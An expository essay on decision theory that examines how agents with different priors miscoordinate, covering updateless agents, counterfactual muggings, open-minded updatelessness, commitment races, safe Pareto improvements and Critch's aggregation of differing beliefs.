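Before they start, each hunter is almost certain that it will learn the truth and that the other won't. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because both hunters come to expect the same share of fresh tracks in future, though they disagree about what the tracks mean.

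Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which agents know how to read the evidence can be turned into one like this, with lasting disagreement, by adding an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about how to read it. Whether a particular kind of small uncertainty has this effect depends on how fast an agent's probabilities fall as the share of fresh tracks moves away from what it expected. Suppose A expects 60% fresh tracks in a plentiful year, while B expects 80% in a plentiful year and 20% in a scarce one. The share turns out to be 60%, which is 20 points from B's figure for a plentiful year and 40 from its figure for a scarce one. If B's probabilities follow a narrow bell curve, this difference is enough to make B almost certain that the year is plentiful, as A is. If they fall only with the inverse square of the distance, a 60% share is just four times as likely in a plentiful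 year as in a scarce one. Starting from even odds, B then gives a plentiful year a probability of only 80%, however small its uncertainty was, while A is almost certain.

When the uncertainty is small, the agents' beliefs first move close together and stay close for a long time before the finer details of the evidence drive them apart. Disagreement is therefore somewhat less of a concern for agents with limited evidence.

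Shared evidence can also make coordination worse. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, describes a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. In state 1, they get 2 each if both choose the first action and nothing if both choose the second. In state 0, they get nothing if both choose the first and 1 each if both choose the second. If their actions differ, each gets 1/2 in either state.

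Suppose both players give state 1 a prior of 60%. Without evidence, both choose the first action and expect 1.2. If they had plenty of evidence and knew how to interpret it, they would expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. But suppose they expect slightly different frequencies of signals, and each would take a surprising frequency as a sign that the signals were misleading. Each then expects to learn the true state while the other reaches the opposite conclusion. Both therefore expect to choose different actions and get 1/2, which is less than 1.2, so they would rather play before the evidence arrives.

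### Updateless agents without linked branches

When no branches are linked, the best policy leads to the same actions as updating, so shared evidence helps updateless agents as much as it helps updating ones.

Suppose two updateless hunters have the sceptic's and the optimist's priors about how often a stag passes their posts. They will watch for some days and then choose what to hunt. If they hunt stag together, each gets 4 if a stag comes and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth 3, so hunting stag together is worthwhile if the chance of a stag is at least 75%. With no evidence, the optimist would hunt stag and the sceptic hare. With 100 days of evidence, the optimist's policy is to hunt stag if there have been at least 74 sightings, and the sceptic's is to do so if there have been at least 81, so the policies conflict at seven of the 101 possible counts. With 1,000 days, the thresholds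 are 749 and 756, and the policies conflict at seven of the 1,001 possible counts.

### Evidence before and after the branches separate

When branches are linked, agents can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. In the two-player mugging, seeing the coin land heads did not make A's and B's policies converge, and stronger evidence of the result, such as a video of the toss, would not either. The merging theorem is about updated probabilities, which these agents don't use to compare the two branches.

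Evidence can still help if it arrives before the branches separate. Suppose A and B first watch 20 ordinary tosses of the same coin, and 10 land tails. The predictor then makes its offer about the next toss, and the prize for tails depends only on what the agents would have done on heads after the same 20 tosses. A policy can treat each possible record of those tosses separately, and within each one the agents weigh heads and tails on the next toss by their probabilities given that record.

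Suppose A starts as if it had seen one head and one tail, and B as if it had seen nineteen heads and one tail. Their priors on tails are then 0.5 and 0.05, as before. After the 20 tosses, A's probability of tails is 11/22 = 0.5, and B's is 11/40 = 0.275. B's probability is now well above the break-even point of 1/11, so B also prefers both paying to both refusing, though both agents remain updateless. Only evidence that distinguishes the linked branches, such as seeing the next toss land heads, leaves the weights the agents give those branches unchanged.

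### Paying every week for the same coin

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagines a predictor that comes back every week. Each time it asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the original toss. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have handed over the $100. With a prior of 0.5, a policy of paying in any given week is worth

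0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

This is as true of the hundredth week as of the first, so an updateless agent pays for ever. (Demski assumes that the agent can afford it and values every dollar equally.)

Demski expects many readers to lose their enthusiasm as the weeks go by, especially if the predictor uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. The agent would then be paying for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

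In comments on Demski's post, Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay, and another reader compared the case to a single mugging paid in instalments. The comparison seems fair if the prior was right. Demski conceded that the example mainly appeals to people who already share the intuition.

Repetition makes a difference in priors more expensive. The break-even prior in this game is 1/101, so an agent with a prior of 0.5 pays and an agent with a prior of 0.005 refuses. If both must be willing to pay for either to win a prize, the first agent loses $100 a week forever. Nothing they see during those weeks gives either a reason to change.

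### Lizard World

Demski's other example concerns an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. Because their reward depends on how the agent would behave on Earth, an updateless agent may refuse a counterfactual mugging there to please the lizards, even though it knows it is on Earth and will never meet them.

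The prior on Lizard World doesn't have to be anywhere near 50%. Suppose a policy of paying on Earth is worth $450, as in the first version of the mugging, and the lizards offer $100,000 for a policy of refusing.

| Prior on Lizard World | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | $445.50 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| **0.1%** | $449.55 | $100 | Pay |

Two agents could agree about the coin and both know they are on Earth, but still act differently because one originally thought Lizard World was ten times as likely as the other did.

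Demski uses the example to argue that updatelessness can conflict with learning. An agent that must learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which gives some weight to a vast range of hypotheses. Many of these will resemble Lizard World. Others will reward the opposite behaviour, but there is no reason to expect the opposing incentives to cancel exactly.

Dai replied that updating agents can have foolish priors too. For example, an agent that starts out convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples will not eat them. Dai thought that a reasonable prior would give such hypotheses little weight. Demski answered that an updating agent is also protected by evidence, which can lower the probability of a bad hypothesis, whereas an updateless agent keeps the original weight. This difference is real, but a god who acts only after death may leave no evidence for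 an updating agent to use.

### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways to define learning for an updateless agent. Here P₀ is the agent's prior, and Pₙ is that prior updated on the first n observations.

The first condition is Learning-UDT, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. It requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior as well as under each updated version. This is impossible in the weekly mugging, because paying is always optimal under P₀, while refusing is always optimal under a prior updated on the toss. An agent can meet this condition and keep the ordinary updateless rule only if its prior limits how far one branch can influence decisions in another.

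Eventual Learning instead changes the rule so that at each time t, the agent follows the best policy under Pₙ, where n depends on t and grows without limit. The agent eventually takes every fact into account, but it can remain updateless about recent ones. If it waits a year to update on the coin toss, it pays the weekly predictor 52 times, $5,200 in all, and then stops. Had the coin landed the other way, it would have received $520,000. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss.

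Demski wants an agent to learn slowly enough to pay when the coins are new, but the conditions don't specify how fast it should learn, so an agent that updates immediately also satisfies Eventual Learning. Demski presents Eventual Learning mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

Eventual Learning would help two agents with different priors. They would plan with ordinary updated probabilities that lagged behind the evidence, so their expectations would merge if they saw the same evidence and agreed on what was possible. However, they would have to give up the benefits of old links, and they would need similar delays. Suppose both start with a prior of 0.5 in the weekly mugging, and neither can win a prize unless both are willing to pay. If A waits 52 weeks and B waits 26, A pays alone for 26 weeks, which costs it $2,600 with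 no chance of a prize for those weeks.

### Would an agent undo its own learning?

The main objection, which Demski presents as a dialogue with a critic, is that an agent that plans to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never will. Judged by a prior of 0.5, it loses $4,950 every week it refuses the predictor. The alternative is to keep the updateless rule and choose a prior that allows only limited links. The critic replies that this would be a delusion unless the links are limited in reality too, and Demski concedes, at least for now, that they are not.

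Demski first answers that updateless agents might rewrite themselves too. Nobody has proved a "tiling theorem" showing that they only want successors that follow the same rule. Demski suspects that an agent with a broad prior would change itself out of ignorance alone. A commenter gave another reason to doubt that such a theorem holds in general. The things correlated with an agent's decision today may differ from those correlated with its decision years later, so the agent might not trust its later self to choose. Demski thought a suitable assumption could rule this out.

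The second answer is that the critic takes the prior for granted. Suppose people want to build an updateless AI that acts on human beliefs, but they cannot tell which of two priors represents those beliefs. They would want the AI to find out and use the right one, rather than give weight to both forever. Demski argues that agents are in a similar position with their own priors, because they are still working out which prior they ought to have.

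This is the stronger answer, because the first shows only that both kinds of agent may be unstable. It supports revising a prior that the agent has reason to distrust, but it doesn't explain why an agent should stop paying when it still thinks 0.5 was the right prior for the coin. Martín Soto made a more general criticism in the comments. He argued that for any fact, an agent must either update and lose the strategic advantage of not doing so, or refuse to update and stay committed to its starting point. Soto doubts that any general rule can identify in advance which updates are safe.

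### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may also have a poor prior because a possibility never occurred to it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (*Open-minded updatelessness*, 2023) compare this to discovering a crucial rule halfway through a board game. Ordinary updating doesn't help, because it only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with its past actions. It still doesn't update on its observations, even if one of them made it think of the new possibility.

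Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, and Alice sees the move before she chooses. A normal opponent predicts her policy perfectly. It swerves if she would dare even after it dared, and otherwise it dares. A "crazy" opponent always dares. Let p be Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy. Her utilities are:

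| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always dare** | 0 (opponent swerves) | −10 (crash) | −10p |
| **Swerve if the opponent dares** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The best policy changes at p = 1/10. The branches are linked here too, because a normal opponent's move depends on what Alice would do if it dared. If p is 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, so an updateless Alice chooses it. If her opponent then dares, she can infer that it is crazy, but she still dares and they crash.

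Now suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be crazy. She plans to always dare and is sure her opponent will swerve. The opponent dares instead, and she realises it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she still dares. If she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been. If she settles on 1/2, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, she keeps daring.

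### Taking advantage of an open mind

A normal opponent can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same opponent.

Macé and colleagues also define a version that revises its policy only when opponents could not exploit the revision in this way. In this game it always dares, which is worth −5 when p is 1/2. In general, no rule can both choose the best policy under the revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer choosing the best policy. An Alice who had known about crazy opponents all along would also have planned to swerve, and a normal opponent would have exploited that too. Swerving loses 1 to a normal opponent but avoids losing 10 to a crazy one.

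The argument is convincing if Alice trusts her revised prior. She has more reason to worry if her opponent can choose which possibilities to bring to her attention. The paper suggests that an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only in certain circumstances, such as when staying open might take too much computation or lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because they find it easier to predict.

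### Different principles for setting priors

Two open-minded agents can still disagree, because Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior. One option they mention is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. Another is to consider how evolution might have shaped the opponent. An agent using the principle of indifference would set p at 1/2 and swerve, while one reasoning from evolution might set it at 5% and dare.

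Even two agents who both apply the principle of indifference may disagree about p. If one divides opponents into normal and crazy, it sets p to 1/2. If the other distinguishes ten kinds of normal opponent and one crazy kind, it sets p to 1/11, which is just low enough for always daring to be the best policy.

"Reverse Bayesianism" is the view that a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. On this view, if A thought one hypothesis twice as likely as another, and B thought it half as likely, they would still disagree by the same factor after adding a third. Critics point out that becoming aware of a new possibility can itself be relevant to the relative probabilities of the old ones.

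A discovery can even make agents who began with a common prior disagree. Suppose A and B both start with a prior of 0.5 on tails in the two-player mugging, then realise that the predictor might be using a trick coin that always lands heads. A decides it should have given this a probability of 50%, and B decides 90%. Their revised priors on tails are 0.25 and 0.05. B's is below 1/11, so B refuses to pay, although both would have paid if neither had thought of trick coins.

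Talking would help if only one agent had thought of a possibility, since an open-minded agent can revise its prior as soon as someone mentions it. Agents who knew of the same possibilities, divided them up in the same way and accepted the same principle would arrive at the same prior, even if they started with very different ones. Macé and colleagues would like to let agents revise their priors when they discover better principles, but are not sure that any reasonable principles exist.

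## What happens when the agents' interests conflict as well?

In a stag hunt, both hunters prefer the same outcome, and only doubt about the partner keeps them from reaching it. Agents who bargain also want different outcomes. Different priors can then do more harm, because one agent may refuse to concede, believing that the other will concede.

### A threat and two estimates

Jesse Clifton, who also worked on open-minded updatelessness, discusses this danger in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. Clifton imagines several developers, each deploying an AI agent to act for them. Even if the developers agree on which outcomes are fair, their agents can clash in two ways. First, many combinations of agents could produce a fair outcome, and an agent from one combination may do badly against an agent from another. Clifton calls this the equilibrium selection problem.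 Second, the agents will have private information, for example about their goals or abilities, so each needs a prior about what the others know. Getting these priors to fit together is the prior selection problem. Clifton doesn't expect agents from different developers to share a prior unless someone arranges it, because many priors may be reasonable and it is hard to learn another agent's private information by observing it.

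In Clifton's example, a threatener demands resources from a target and says it will do serious harm if the target refuses. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out the threat, and others can only bluff. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. If the target assigns probability p to the threat being a real commitment, its expected loss from refusing is 100p, so it gives in only if p is above 20%.

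Carrying out the threat hurts the threatener too, so a threatener that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to give in. That depends on its estimate of p. (Bluffing costs nothing, so hearing a threat doesn't tell the target which kind of threatener it faces.)

| Threatener's estimate of p | Target's actual p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 30% | Threatener commits, target gives in |
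| **10%** | 10% | Threatener doesn't commit |
| **10%** | 30% | Threatener doesn't commit, though the target would have given in |
| **30%** | 10% | Threatener commits, target refuses, and both suffer |

The harm occurs only when the target's figure is below 20% and the threatener's estimate of it is above 20%. This can't happen if both use the same figure and know that they do, so Clifton would like developers to agree beforehand on how to set a common prior for the most dangerous encounters. But a common prior doesn't protect the target from extortion, since the target still loses 20 when the shared figure is 30%.

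An updateless target would also consider how its policy affects whether anyone threatens it. Suppose some threateners foresee the target's policy and commit only if the target would give in, while the rest commit regardless. Let x be the target's prior probability that it will meet the second kind. A target that gives in loses 20 in both cases. A target that refuses has an expected loss of 100x, because the first kind never threatens a target that would refuse. The target therefore refuses if x is below 20%, and it keeps refusing even after a threat has shown that it faces the second kind. Alice faced the same choice against a possibly crazy driver. The threatener may also be updateless, with a prior on which nearly all targets give in. It then carries out its threat against a target that refuses, and each agent has followed the best policy under its own prior.

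### Is the problem the prior or the partner?

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied to Clifton that the underlying problem is that an agent doesn't know its partner. The best action depends heavily on the partner, and an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. Shah pointed out that developers who could coordinate fully might as well deploy a single agent or give their two agents matching priors. He added that an agent with well-specified beliefs about its partner would avoid these problems, but that the two agents usually can't both have such beliefs. Agent A's beliefs about agent B would have to include B's beliefs about A, so A would need a full set of beliefs about itself.

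Michael Dennis answered that game theorists already avoid this regress, much as Harsanyi did, by giving each agent beliefs about a shared set of possible worlds. The agents don't have to agree on how probable those worlds are. Clifton observed that standard game theory usually also specifies a common prior, and choosing that prior is the prior selection problem. Clifton also noted that developers with different goals can still coordinate to make sure their agents know the relevant facts about each other.

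Shah's diagnosis fits the threat example well. A threatener that knew the target's figure was 10% would not have committed, even if its own prior was quite different. But knowing the partner isn't always enough. In the two-player mugging, A could have kept its $100 if it had learned that B would refuse, but neither agent would have won the prize.

### Commitment races

The threatener in Clifton's example gains by binding itself before the target does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when several agents try this. The agents choose only by expected consequences, so once one has committed, the others give way because that is their best response. Each agent therefore wants to commit first.

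An agent commits "first" if it settles its policy before it learns or works out the other's, even if the other agent settled its own policy earlier. If an agent thinks hard about its opponent, it may conclude that the opponent will stand firm, and then it will yield. So it can seem better to commit before thinking much about the opponent. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so an agent may make them when it knows very little.

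Chicken shows how priors enter into this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version in which a driver gets 5 for daring while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other dares, 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. Suppose each driver can either commit to daring or wait to see whether the other has committed. A driver who waits swerves if the other has committed, and two drivers who both wait both swerve. Let w be a driver's prior probability that the other will wait. The two policies are worth:

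- Commit: 5w − 9(1 − w) = 14w − 9
- Wait: 3w + 1(1 − w) = 2w + 1

Committing is better if w is above 5/6, or about 83%.

| A's w | B's w | A's policy | B's policy | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 0.9 | Commit | Commit | −9, −9 |
| **0.9** | 0.7 | Commit | Wait | 5, 1 |
| **0.7** | 0.7 | Wait | Wait | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, if the agents differ in how confident they are in each other, one of them could end up hunting alone. Here the difference in the second row prevents a crash, and the crash in the first row happens because the drivers are equally overconfident. Either driver would have waited if it alone had known the other's estimate.

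Agents can also commit to incompatible ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When the two systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

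Suppose A and B use different bargaining solutions to divide a cake, and get nothing if they can't agree. B's utility is its share of the cake, and A's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A 33% and B 67%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 38% and B 62%. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, together they demand 105% of the cake, so they can't agree. If A instead demanded its Nash share and B its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they would demand only 95% and could easily agree.

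*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents have no reason to hurry. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the post, an agent only has to decide before it reads the other players' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for them to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so a capable agent has time to think carefully. This is a good answer to the worry about haste, but in the table above, w would still determine what both drivers did even if they thought for as long as they liked about everything except each other's commitments.

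### Would more intelligent agents avoid the problem?

Martín Soto, who raised the worry on LessWrong that updateless agents with different beliefs would miscoordinate, thinks the difficulty would remain even if agents were not hasty. The trade-off that Soto raised in reply to Demski also arises between agents, because others may be able to exploit an agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns. Soto argues that any rule for when to take that risk must rely on the agent's beliefs. If an agent tried to learn everything first and then choose which information to use, that choice would depend on everything it had learned, so others could exploit it too.

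Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, replied that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent still learns, but responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. This keeps information from harming the agent, so it has no reason to fear information. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, in which a perverse agent punishes others for learning even though doing so leaves it worse off.

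Soto accepted this account of updatelessness but said it did not solve the problem. In Chicken, for example, a driver can wait and respond to what the other driver has done, or commit to an action regardless. An updateless driver can adopt either policy without avoiding information, but it has to choose between them using its prior, and a driver with a different prior may choose differently.

Yudkowsky and Soto also disagree about whether greater intelligence would help. Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to find a way to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Soto distinguishes tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go, from tasks that get harder as the agent improves, such as beating a copy of itself. Soto puts coordination in the second group because smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more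 for themselves. The comparison with Go is fair for bargaining, where one side's gain is partly the other's loss, but much weaker for a stag hunt, where neither hunter gains by outwitting the other.

Soto also gave rough probabilities for several hopes about superintelligent agents, including that most will be updateless to a similar and high degree, and that they will easily reach outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Soto saw no grounds for calling this very likely (above 80%) and put it below 50%. Soto based these estimates on personal judgement rather than a model.

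Yudkowsky proposes a more specific way to deal with aggressive commitments. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one says it will accept no less than $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it should agree with a probability just under 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for $5. If the agents sincerely disagree about what is fair, they fail to make a deal about one time in six, which is much better than certain conflict.

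A critic objected that this deters only agents that respond to incentives. Others may already have committed to their demands, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's agent commits to its response. Wei Dai doubted that a good general solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and said the proposal shows what a solution should look like.

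Neither side has proved its case. Yudkowsky explains why an updateless agent doesn't expect to lose by learning, but that expectation comes from the agent's own prior, and he has not shown that two such agents with different priors will choose compatible policies. Soto has shown that they might choose incompatible ones, but not that capable agents would have priors that clash. Soto also grants that most thinking about other agents may be safe, and that practical measures could nearly eliminate the problem.

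### Safe Pareto improvements

One such measure, a safe Pareto improvement, lets agents reach an agreement without first settling whose expectations are right. A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to play a game for them. They ask whether the players can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as before, without assigning probabilities to how the representatives will play.

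Ordinary agreements often fail this test. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria (2025)* gives the example of deciding whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each, where the better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, a driver who dares gets 5 if the other swerves and −9 if both dare. Suppose each driver plans to dare and is 90% sure that the other will swerve. Each then expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. Each would expect only 3 from a fair coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves, so both refuse the toss, dare, and get −9.

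Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how the drivers could still agree on something better. In one example, B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never concede on its own, because it always gets more by swerving. But the total is 8 if B concedes and at most 6 otherwise, so both can gain if A compensates B.

The drivers first play a "token game", in which they write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. They have already committed to how they will act on each result. If A wrote "dare" and B wrote "swerve", for example, B concedes and A pays it 3. If both wrote "dare", they use a lottery in which both really dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, giving each an average payoff of −2.

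| Choices | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares, B swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **A swerves, B dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which action is best given a driver's beliefs, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the drivers will make the same choices as in Chicken. No payoff is lower than before, so both drivers can accept the token game whatever they expect. The two overconfident drivers each expect 4.3 from it instead of 3.6. They still both dare, because the agreement doesn't remove the difference in their priors, but they each get −2 instead of −9.

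An outsider's prior about the drivers can also help, even if the drivers don't agree on one themselves. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, the payoffs add up to 6 unless both drivers dare, when they add up to −18. The drivers could agree never to crash, and to make payments so that each still ends up with what Chicken would have given it. This would leave a surplus of 24 whenever both chose "dare". They could sell the right to that surplus in advance and split the price. A buyer who thinks each driver has a 1/6 chance of daring would value it at 24/36, or about 0.67.

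The assumption that agents play rescaled games in the same way may fail for updateless agents if the game is one of several linked branches. Suppose A dares. In Chicken, B does 10 better by swerving (1 against −9). A predictor in another branch rewards B if B would dare, but B's prior makes this reward worth only 7 on the same scale, so B swerves. In the token game, swerving is only 5 better (3 against −2), so if the predictor rewards daring there as well, B dares. A then gets −2 instead of the 5 it would have got in Chicken. To be safe for updateless agents, a change to the game has to account for everything else that depends on their policies.

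### Which improvement?

A game may have many safe improvements, and the agents can disagree about which to adopt. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses two sides who would otherwise fight over a pie. They could divide it in proportion to their chances of winning. But if fighting is harmful enough, either side can point out that both would also be better off than if they fought, even if that side got the whole pie.

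Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When the players could pay each other, token games offered safe improvements much more often, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement, since they let the players shift gains from one to the other.

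DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. The players have their own beliefs about what the other will submit, and these can be wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that "renegotiate", in three steps:

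1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, follow a default plan.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their default plans.
3. Compare the improvements that the two programs propose on that outcome. If they match, carry out the improvement. If not, follow the default plan.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that making their programs renegotiate leaves players no worse off by their own beliefs, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, notes in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that letting agents read each other's programs can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting.

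The programs must still propose the same improvement. To make this easier, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. A selection rule then picks an outcome that is in both sets, choosing one for which no other shared outcome is better for both players. Each set can depend on the other program, so a player can accept a modest outcome with a stubborn partner without having to settle for it with a generous one.

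In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, both insist on their favourite slot and they don't meet. Under assumptions that again rule out punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to refuse sets that guarantee each of them its worst payoff from any Pareto-optimal outcome. Here that is 1 each, which the third slot provides. A coin toss between the first two slots would give each side 2 on average, but the players don't always have an incentive to go beyond the guarantee, so clashing priors could still leave each with half that amount.

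### From stag and hare to mutual stag

Renegotiation works much better in Skyrms's stag hunt. Suppose A's prior leads it to hunt stag by default and B's leads it to hunt hare, so that they would get 0 and 3. If both programs renegotiate and propose mutual stag, each finds that the defaults don't match but the proposals do, and hunts stag, so both get 4. B's doubts about A no longer matter, because B hunts stag only after checking that A will too.

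Mutual stag is the only Pareto-optimal outcome, so the agents have nothing left to bargain over and the guarantee is 4 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, prove a related result for players who can credibly reveal their default choices and jointly commit to act on them. Once dominated actions are set aside, a safe improvement exists exactly when at least one possible outcome is not Pareto-optimal. In the stag hunt, three of the four outcomes are not Pareto-optimal. If the hunters can sign a binding agreement, they don't need to reveal their defaults. They can agree to hunt stag, because neither can get more than 4 in any other outcome.

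A hunter whose default is hare takes no risk by renegotiating. It gets 4 if the proposals match and 3 if they don't, even if the partner tries to punish it. Any chance that the partner will renegotiate makes this worthwhile, so two hare hunters with very different priors would both have a reason to do it. Renegotiating is risky for a hunter whose default is stag, because some partners might hunt stag with a program that doesn't renegotiate but hunt hare with one that does. Meeting such a partner would cut its payoff from 4 to 0. It should renegotiate only if it thinks it is less likely to meet such a partner than one that would leave it hunting alone if it didn't renegotiate.

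The agents don't need a common prior for any of this, but they must be able to read each other's programs, so the method doesn't work for Treutlein's agents in distant parts of the universe. They must also recognise the same format for renegotiation, and their proposals must match. If A proposes only mutual stag and B proposes only mutual hare, which is also better than A hunting stag alone, they return to their defaults and A gets nothing. Proposing sets of outcomes solves this if B's set includes both mutual hare and mutual stag, because both sets then contain mutual stag.

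Finally, both agents must consider the proposed outcome an improvement, and whether they do can depend on their priors. In the two-player mugging, the programs could renegotiate from a mismatch to an outcome where both pay if B's prior on tails is 0.1. If it is 0.05, B's program would reject the proposal unless A offered something in return.

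## Can agents agree on one policy while keeping their own priors?

In the two-player mugging, B would join a policy of paying if A offered it enough in return, even though the two would still disagree about the coin. Agents can often settle on a joint policy without agreeing on any probabilities. A theorem of Harsanyi's is the usual starting point for working out which joint policies are worth having, but it applies only to people who share the same beliefs.

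### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi considered a group of people who all maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities. Someone chooses on the group's behalf, also by maximising expected utility, and respects the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the chooser. As Dietrich (2021) explains in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, the chooser's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. For two people, leaving out an additive constant, it is

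U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

The weights determine how much each person counts, and they stay the same whatever happens. The theorem doesn't determine what they should be.

The result breaks down when people have different beliefs, because the chooser then needs a single set of probabilities as well as a single utility function. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, showed that such a chooser can respect the Pareto principle only through a kind of dictatorship, where one member's views decide the matter. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends this to people who consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. Even if these people disagree only slightly, the chooser still has to ignore somebody unless there is one distribution that everyone finds most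 plausible.

Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Owner A is 90% sure of red, and owner B is 90% sure of green. Both would like the robot to give A the whole cake if it sees red and B the whole cake if it sees green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split.

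A robot that puts a fixed weight on each owner's utility can't follow that policy:

| Weight on A | What the robot does, whatever the tint | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | Gives B the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| **Between 1/3 and 2/3** | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| **Above 2/3** | Gives A the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions and could choose between them based on the tint. Even then, one owner expects at most 20.

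### A weighted sum with two sets of beliefs

In Critch's general model, two parties, A and B, choose a policy for a machine that will act on behalf of both. The machine makes observations and takes actions over a fixed number of steps. The parties agree on which observations and actions are possible, but each has its own utility function and beliefs about how the world works. E_A(π) is the expected utility of policy π to A under A's beliefs, and E_B(π) is its expected utility to B under B's beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy is better for both.

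Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are weights w_A and w_B, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

w_A × E_A(π) + w_B × E_B(π)

Harsanyi's formula also has two weights, but it uses one set of probabilities for both parties. The formula here uses each party's own beliefs to calculate that party's expected utility.

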